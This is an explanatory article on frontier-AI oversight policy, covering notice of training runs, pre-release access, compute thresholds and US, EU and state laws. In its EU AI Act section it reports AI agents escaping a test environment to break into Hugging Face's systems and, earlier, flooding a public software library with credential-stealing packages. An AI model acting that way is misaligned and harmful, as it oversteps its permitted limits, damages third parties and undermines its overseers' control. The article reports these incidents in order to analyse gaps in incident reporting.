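# Light-touch oversight of frontier AI through notice of training runs and government access before release

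## What is light-touch oversight of frontier AI, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Light-touch oversight of frontier AI is a set of policies that let a government monitor the most powerful AI models without requiring developers to get permission to build or release them. Developers tell the government about very large training runs and let officials test new models before release. The government can still intervene if a model poses a serious and imminent danger. Supporters present this as a middle course between leaving the industry alone and licensing it the way governments license banks and medicines. The United States, the European Union and Britain have each tried some version of it.

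### Frontier models and training runs

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) restricted the term to models that could also threaten public safety on a large scale, for instance by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon or by carrying out devastating cyberattacks. They wrote "could" because many of the practices they proposed would apply before anyone knows what a given model can do. A narrow program that only designs toxic molecules is not a frontier model, however dangerous it may be.

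Developers make such a model in a training run. Thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, often for months, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the data well. Further training usually follows, to make the model more useful or better behaved. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. This depends mainly on how many weights the model has, how much data the developer uses and how many times the model processes that data (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Training runs have grown fast. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many.

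Lawmakers use such totals as thresholds, attaching duties only to runs above 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Part of the appeal is that there are few runs to watch. Belfield estimated in 2024 that only a few companies could train at the frontier, and only once or twice a year.

### The stages at which a government could step in

Before training, developers can report only their plans, including how large the run will be, what abilities they expect the model to have, and how they will protect it from theft. The government can then raise concerns before developers spend money on the run. During training, developers save copies of the unfinished model, which they or outside testers can examine for dangerous abilities.

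After training a model, developers commonly use it themselves before releasing it. A law that covers only products on sale will not cover this internal deployment. Sastry and colleagues argue that some risks may be worse at this stage than after release, since a model inside the company may have access to private code and even its own weights. Thieves could also steal the model before it is released.

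A developer can release a model to chosen partners, sell access to it over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. This choice determines what a government can still do afterwards. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can monitor it, restrict it or switch it off, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. Weights can also leak when a developer shares them with a limited group. Anderljung and colleagues cite LLaMA, which Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites.

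### A scale from no rules to licensing

The three light-touch measures are notice, pre-release access and emergency orders. Notice is a developer's report that it plans, is carrying out or has finished a large training run. Pre-release access, or preview, lets a government body use and test a model before customers or the public can. An emergency order is a temporary command to stop or limit the training, use or release of a dangerous model. These three measures fall between two more familiar approaches, published safety policies and licensing.

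| Step | What developers do | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| No special rules | Obey the general law | Only under general law |
| Published safety policies | Publish how they test for severe risks and limit them; under some laws, report serious incidents | No |
| Notice | Tell the government about large training runs | No |
| Access without a veto | Let officials test a model before release | No, though officials can warn and prepare |
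| Emergency powers | Obey a temporary order to halt or limit a model | Yes, for a time, in a grave case |
| Licensing | Wait for permission to train or release | Yes, by withholding permission |

Most of these steps have real examples. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares these laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required notice of training runs. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), provides for voluntary government access of up to 30 days. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would provide emergency powers. A commentary on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, describes it as mainly a visibility bill, backed by strong government powers.

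A licence can cover different things. *The AI regulator's toolbox* distinguishes licensing a whole organisation, as in banking, from approving a single training run, as with clinical trials. Anderljung and colleagues also distinguish licensing development from licensing wide release.

The scale does not show whether a step is voluntary or compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which every frontier model must undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Access would be compulsory, but the evaluators could not block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for them. Under Trump's order, a developer may decline to give access.

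*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes government access from the access independent evaluators need to check a model's safety and the access security teams want so they can repair their own software. A developer may grant some of these kinds of access and not others.

### Where the word "light" stops applying

Observers disagree about what counts as light-touch. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's CSET, applies "relatively light-touch" to modest steps that build on companies' existing safety frameworks. Others use the phrase for nearly anything short of a veto. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams used it in the title of their commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. They were comparing the order with an idea that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic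 adviser, had floated in May 2026. Hassett wanted developers to release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about how far the order goes. Arnold & Porter titled its 2026 piece *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, while Kevin Frazier, in a co-written piece for the legal site Lawfare, called the preview provision "conspicuously hands-off". Much of the disagreement depends on the baseline. A voluntary preview is a large step compared with the administration's first year, but a small one compared with drug approval.

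Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, concluded that a supposedly light system had become "a licensing system in disguise", since companies that skipped the voluntary tests could now expect retaliation. The left-leaning Center for American Progress similarly concluded that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step had created one. According to another article in Lawfare, the same worry had already arisen in the fight over the order's drafting, when the question was "whether voluntary stays voluntary".

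Most of these writers consider oversight light if a developer can listen to officials, disagree and still release the model. Emergency powers are a borderline case. They let the government block a release, but the developer can go ahead unless the government acts, whereas under licensing the developer must wait for approval. If the government issued emergency orders routinely, this difference would disappear.

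### The argument for visibility

The case for notice and preview starts from an imbalance of knowledge between AI developers and governments. A frontier training run ties up a large part of a company's computing power for months, and the company plans it and, as Belfield notes, assesses its risks internally before starting. Staff then measure the model as it trains and try it out when it is finished. Belfield says that until shortly before he wrote in 2024, governments learned of a new frontier model from the public announcement, unless the company chose to tell them sooner.

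A government that learns late what a new AI model can do has little time to prepare defences. If a model can find flaws in the software that hospitals or power grids depend on, their operators need a warning so they can repair those flaws before attackers can use such a model to find them. Weeks of notice may then help more than any rule about the model itself.

Learning about AI development late also leads to poor rules. Anderljung and colleagues argue that regulators who do not understand an industry may aim at the wrong targets, choose remedies that do not work or cause unintended harm. Sastry and colleagues point out that if the law requires safety measures during training, officials can penalise a firm for skipping them only if they find out. They also think countries could benefit from seeing how their rivals use computing power. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile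 strength created political pressure for a bigger American arsenal. Better information might prevent a similar scare over AI, though they grant that it could intensify a race in some cases.

This argument does not settle what the government should do with the information. People can accept the argument whether they expect strict regulation to become necessary or hope the evidence will show that it is unnecessary.

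The argument depends on disputed premises. The main premise behind requiring notice is that the size of a training run predicts how dangerous the model will be. Officials would rather regulate abilities directly, but developers often discover these only after training, so officials have to use the number of training operations as a proxy. Sastry and colleagues consider this number a good rough guide for general-purpose frontier models but a poor one for some narrow systems. Belfield's version of the argument also assumes that progress will keep coming largely from more computing power.

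To use what developers tell them, officials also need staff who can interpret test results and judge a company's account of them. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without such staff may fall under the influence of the firms it oversees. Access before release also gives the government nothing if CAISI is too busy to examine the model.

The government must also keep the reported information secure. Sastry and colleagues expect that an agency holding every developer's training plans would attract both foreign and commercial spies. An official who left for a job at a rival company could also take valuable knowledge along. If leaks spread dangerous methods, reporting would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Anderljung and colleagues would limit this risk by collecting only what is clearly necessary and showing it to few people.

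### From the 2023 commitments to Claude Mythos

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration and reporting requirements, along with safety standards and ways to enforce them. The group included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They saw licensing as an option for the highest-risk activities but thought it could be excessive for the models of the time.

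In the same month, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by several AI companies, set out in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model released by then. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test these models for weaknesses (red-teaming), with attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and models' ability to copy themselves. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, publish reports on significant new models and work towards sharing information about dangerous abilities with governments and one another. No company promised to announce a training run in advance or to let officials test a model before release. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations,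 and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

Biden's executive order followed that autumn. Trump rescinded it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future belonged to those who build, not those who wring their hands about safety. Some testing still went on by agreement. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI had been offering models to the government before release since 2024.

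A model's skill at hacking revived the subject. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic decided against general release and gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws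 first. It was also discussing the model with US officials.

The episode illustrates the argument for visibility. A private company had found an ability with consequences for national security, and it chose who would have that ability, when and on what terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting, and federal agencies rushed to get access. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos and the White House was weighing a formal government role in vetting new models. Hassett made his remark about drugs that week. Some other officials wanted the government to see models before release but have no power to block them, which is close to what Trump signed on 2 June.

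Mythos probably sped up a change that had already partly begun. One source told Axios that work on a related framework for testing AI in government use predated the model (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). Mehta and Williams at CSIS doubted that much had changed, since the order was voluntary and the major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. Yet Trump, who had scrapped Biden's reporting rules on his first day, was now inviting companies to show the government their most capable models before release.

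## What must developers tell a government about a large training run?

Two legal regimes have required developers to report large training runs as such: President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025, and the EU's AI Act, which is in force. The American state laws that followed deal mostly with published safety plans and accidents. Britain has no reporting duty, since UK AISI works by agreement with developers.

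### Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require ongoing reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

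Such a company had to report any training under way or planned, and how it was protecting the run from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until the government issued guidance on testing, the company had to report the results of any red-team tests it had run on a few named dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and self-replication.

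The duty applied provisionally above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters had a separate duty to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would need about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations, or about five weeks at a more realistic third of the speed.

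The order also directed Commerce to propose rules that would have required American cloud companies, rather than developers, to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first sent a mandatory survey, on 26 January 2024, to the companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would email the bureau on the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any training run above 10^26 operations and any they planned in the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions on the topics in Biden's order, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 to fix an incomplete answer and seven to clarify anything still vague. A company that stopped training large models would have to keep confirming this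 for seven quarters.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It called the answers "extremely sensitive", promised to treat them as confidential, and asked for advice on how to store them.

Under the reporting schedule, a company that decided on 16 April to start a run did not have to give notice until 15 July, by which time a cluster at the reporting threshold could have finished the run. But companies usually plan frontier runs well ahead, so the six-month forecast should have included most of them.

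### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Biden had no new statute for this, so he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the order relied on Title VII of the Act, which covers information-gathering, and not on Title I, which lets the government compel companies to accept contracts. Under Title VII, officials can still demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, and the Act carries criminal penalties.

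Republicans called this overreach. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, from the Biden years, makes the free-market case at length. It argues that the Congress of 1950 cannot have meant to give presidents control over new technologies, that the link between AI and national defence was barely provable, and that the order amounted to a "backdoor licensing regime".

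The bureau answered the point about defence in its proposed rule, saying that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure. The Act also expressly allows officials to collect information for studies of the industrial base. That power easily covers a survey, but it less clearly covers an indefinite quarterly reporting duty that extends to self-replication tests. Such a duty looks more like safety supervision than a study of industry.

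The charge that Section 4.2 amounted to licensing is weaker, because the section didn't require developers to get approval. The National Taxpayers Union also doubted that the dangers on Biden's list were feasible, but Claude Mythos has since shown that the hacking danger is.

No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked Biden's order, which he did through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce never finished its rule, and no federal duty to report training runs has replaced it. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its model on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thinks the threat concerned Title I, a far more coercive power than the one Republicans had objected to. At that point Congress had extended the Act only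 through September 2026, so a president who wanted to revive Biden's approach would depend on Congress to keep the law in force.

### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate their chips in advance, so they will often know before training ends, and the Commission can then learn of the model while it is still being trained.

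Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which requires more documents. A signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks, and then a report on each model by the time it puts that model on the EU market. The report must include results from evaluations that draw out the model's full abilities, so a company cannot rely on weak tests.

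Developers must also report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes a flaw in how the term is defined. Legislators wrote the definition for AI products with a particular purpose, before they added the rules on general-purpose models, and never adapted it. It covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. Nobody died and nothing physical broke, so on a literal reading OpenAI may have had no duty to report it.

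The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but not an episode two months earlier in which its agents flooded a public software library with packages, some of them built to steal users' credentials. It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The break-in was mainly the work of such a model, but the Act probably covered it because agents running a second model, which OpenAI released that month, also took part.

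The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

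The EU did delay other parts of the Act that summer. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates for "high-risk" AI systems as December 2027 for most and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models went ahead on time. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amending law also widened the AI Office's remit, giving it sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

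It is unclear whether the office can use these powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. So far, the office has mostly asked about things that have already happened.

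### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, do not require a developer to notify the state just because it is starting a training run, however large.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places more duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California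 Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.

Large developers also have a duty that comes closer to notice. Every quarter, they must send the emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials might learn from these summaries about a powerful model that the public has never heard of. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that a company only has to pass on the assessments it chose to make, so a company that assesses risk less thoroughly has less to report.

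The incident reports have a similar weakness. The theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or injury. Another category starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would often have no duty to tell California. The state's Executive Order N-9-26 directs officials to recommend a new definition of an incident that covers cases like the Hugging Face break-in.

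New York's RAISE Act is similar. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, has the same maximum penalties and, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third‑Party Audits of Frontier AI*, the same 72-hour deadline. It adds a yearly independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as a significant step beyond the other two states. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties on safety frameworks and audits begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts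 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That firm considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, while Levi and colleagues call them a patchwork. Congress could override all three, and a later section covers that dispute.

Analysts disagree about how much checking SB 53 allows. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer et al., 2026) presents it as trusting companies to manage their own risks while giving public bodies the means to verify what the companies say. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, finds in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*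 (2026) similarly calls the result a "disclosure of intentions".

The text of the law seems to support the critics, because the emergency office cannot order a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. The Carnegie writers themselves say that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and they describe what they hope SB 53 will become more than what it is now.

### Reports on AI that builds AI

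All these rules treat models as designed by people and produced by large training runs. Developers increasingly use AI to write code and run experiments. If that speeds up research enough, a company's abilities could jump without any single run looking unusual, and a government that counted only the computing operations used in training would miss it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint of August 2026, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would require developers to file disclosures on the automation of AI research every quarter, and again whenever something material changed. The filings would be confidential, and the government would publish only a yearly aggregate summary. Government officials would examine developers and could also send in accredited private verifiers if they had cause for concern. Writing in the defence press in October, DiMolfetta (2026) presented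 the plan in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* as an attempt to give Washington a closer look while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out how the government should deal with developers.

Others have made similar proposals. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. The Institute for Law & AI would add the subject to California's quarterly reports and require developers to update the state within 24 hours if a risk rose well above the level they last reported.

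It is hard to choose a measure of how much AI speeds up a laboratory's research. Benchmark scores show that models can do more research tasks, but not how much faster the laboratory works as a result. If a company reported the share of its code that AI writes, officials would still not know whether the pace of progress had doubled or barely changed. Officials most need to hear about sudden changes, and even a rough figure would show one if every company calculated it the same way each quarter.

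### What officials can do with the reports

| Regime | Who reports | What and when | To whom | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 and proposed rule | Developers above 10^26 operations; owners of large clusters | Current runs and those planned for the next six months, each quarter | Commerce Department | Criminal penalties | Revoked January 2025; rule never final |
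| EU AI Act | Developers above 10^25 operations | Notice within two weeks; serious incidents without undue delay | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework; incidents within 15 days; internal-risk summaries each quarter | Public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force |
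| New York RAISE Act | Developers above $500 million revenue | Safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | Public; Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Incidents within 72 hours; safety framework and yearly audit from 2028 | Public; emergency agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027 |
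| Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan | Large frontier developers | AI's part in research, each quarter and after material changes | Federal government, in confidence | – | Proposal |

Only notice of a planned run gives officials time to prepare before the model exists. They can arrange for testers, ask about security while the company can still improve it, and warn the agencies that might have to respond. They cannot tell from the notice what the model will be able to do. The European notice may come later, but it has firmer consequences because it brings the model under a supervisor that can demand documents and access.

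Incident reports are more useful for preventing the next accident than for dealing with the one they describe. Their value depends on whether officials can warn other companies with the same weakness, which SB 53 does not authorise California to do. Summaries of internal risks could reveal a dangerous unreleased model, but only if the developer has looked for the danger and written it down.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 technical methods, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures for computing power. None has an independent technical way to check those figures or to find a run that a company left out.

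The law offers some substitutes. An Illinois auditor will read the company's records, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) makes clear that the audit tests compliance with the company's own standards, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. The AI Office can request documents and has a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Unlike the later laws, Biden's order required reports on clusters as well as on runs. An official who knew the size of a company's cluster could calculate the most computing it could do in a quarter and ask about any large amount the company had not explained.

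Cloud providers could supply a similar check from their billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari rates this method as ready for use, but it misses companies that train in their own data centres and customers who split a run between providers. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against a company trying to hide its training. Counters built into the chips themselves would be harder to fool. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to reach enough data centres, so a government that ordered them now could not rely on them until the early 2030s.

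## How can a law decide which training runs and models count?

A law that requires developers to report training runs must define which runs it covers. Companies and universities train huge numbers of AI models, nearly all of them harmless. Lawmakers have mostly set a threshold based on the number of computing operations used in training, at 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in the United States.

### Why lawmakers count operations

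In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend setting a threshold by the number of operations used in training. This number is a rough guide to ability, because researchers have found that larger runs reliably reduce a model's prediction errors, and models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. Developers can calculate it at little expense, and they can estimate it before training begins because they must first decide how large a model to build and how much data to use. A company that rents out chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's code. Because very large runs are expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

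The California Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53 each year. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

Heim and Koessler want the threshold to serve only as a first filter. A run above it should lead to a notice and a closer look. Officials should then rely mainly on tests of the model to decide what safeguards it needs, because the size of the run is too crude a measure for that decision.

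### Working out the total

For the main stage of training, called pre-training, developers use a simple estimate:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of weights (also called parameters), and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers divide their text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each weight requires for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, so N counts only the weights used for each token.

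Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active weights on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25

This is nearly five times the European threshold but less than half the American one. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but a rule set at 10^26 would not apply.

The developer might then spend another 6 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and software rewards the successful attempts. This would bring the total to 1.08 × 10^26, which exceeds the American threshold only if the law counts later stages of training.

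Laws differ on which computation they count. The AI Act's recital 111, an explanatory passage, counts fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and the computation used to generate artificial training data. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Biden's order left this unclear.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the computation used in pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. A running total would also be hard to keep, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and often a different company does it.

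That advice is outdated. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts pre-training at 90–99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its Act. Developers now rely far more on later stages. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. The two predicted text about equally well after pre-training, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A law that ignored this stage could miss most of what made o3 a stronger model.

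### How long a large run takes

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. In practice, training might use 40% of that speed. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. The same number of A100s, an older chip, would take about three months.

On the H100 cluster, the model in the example would cross the European threshold on day 3 and finish pre-training on day 14. If reinforcement learning used the chips as efficiently as pre-training did, the run would cross the American threshold on day 29 and end on day 31.

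If a law requires notice only after a run crosses the threshold, the notice may come too late to be useful. If the developer had two weeks from the crossing, the European notice would arrive around day 17, after pre-training was over. Under a 10^26 rule with the same deadline, it would arrive around day 43, when the model might already be on sale. The AI Act partly avoids this by starting the two weeks when the developer learns that the run will cross the threshold. But a developer may not know at the outset how much reinforcement learning it will do, especially if it plans to continue for as long as the model keeps improving. A law based on plans therefore also needs to require developers to update them.

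Larger clusters leave even less time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of just under 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. They use those chips for many purposes, but a company that used a million of them for one training run could reach 10^26 operations in three days.

### A fixed line in a changing field

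Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks from different years on a single scale and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now, and would drop below the European threshold after about 15 months. A fixed threshold would therefore exempt increasingly capable models.

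Developers also keep making their training runs bigger, so more models cross any fixed threshold. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's figures, reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. About 20 models seemed to be above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and none was known to be above 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would be above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The AI Office now has 36 evaluators, so each would have roughly three to nine models to evaluate.

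Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either handle many more models or raise the threshold over time. But raising it to save work would exempt models that better methods have made just as capable as those that first caused concern. Heim and Koessler accept that officials might lower the threshold because of gains in efficiency, or raise it if models of a certain size turn out to be safe.

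The rules for changing the threshold therefore matter nearly as much as the threshold itself. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The technology department can now only recommend changes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that these changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

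The FRONTIER Act would restrict changes to the threshold even more. A Commerce Department official would review the threshold at least every two years and consider advances in efficiency, but could only raise it. If the official found that developers could now train dangerous models with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold.

Legislators have tried to write a compute threshold that adjusts as training becomes more efficient. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, at one point covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a model trained in 2026 would reach that level with about 3 × 10^24 operations. The final bill used fixed numbers instead. Heim and Koessler consider compute adjusted for efficiency, known as effective compute, a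 better guide to risk but much harder to measure.

A law could instead cover every run at least a tenth as large as the biggest so far. Our World in Data's highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the threshold would now be about 9.4 × 10^25, almost the same as the American one. A developer would also need to know the size of its rivals' runs, which companies often keep secret.

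### Ways to stay under the line

Some techniques let a developer build a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. Most have ordinary commercial uses, so a company that stays under the threshold may just be saving money. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much computation several of these techniques save.

One way to get a capable model with less training compute is to build on an existing model. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another, often larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar methods can reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might match one that would have taken 2 × 10^26 from scratch. They want regulators to account for this when they calculate a model's total training compute. That would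 be difficult if the original model belonged to another company, which might not disclose how it was made.

A developer can also train a small model, enlarge it by adding weights and continue training. This reduces the computation needed by 20% to 76%. Even a 20% cut can matter near the threshold, since it would reduce a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9.6 × 10^25.

If a law does not count the computation used for fine-tuning, a developer could stay under the threshold by improving a model just below it instead of training a larger one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% once fine-tuning used 14.4% as much computation as the original training, and proposed counting fine-tuning above 15%. The reinforcement learning in the earlier example used 125% as much computation as pre-training, so it would have counted under a similar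 rule.

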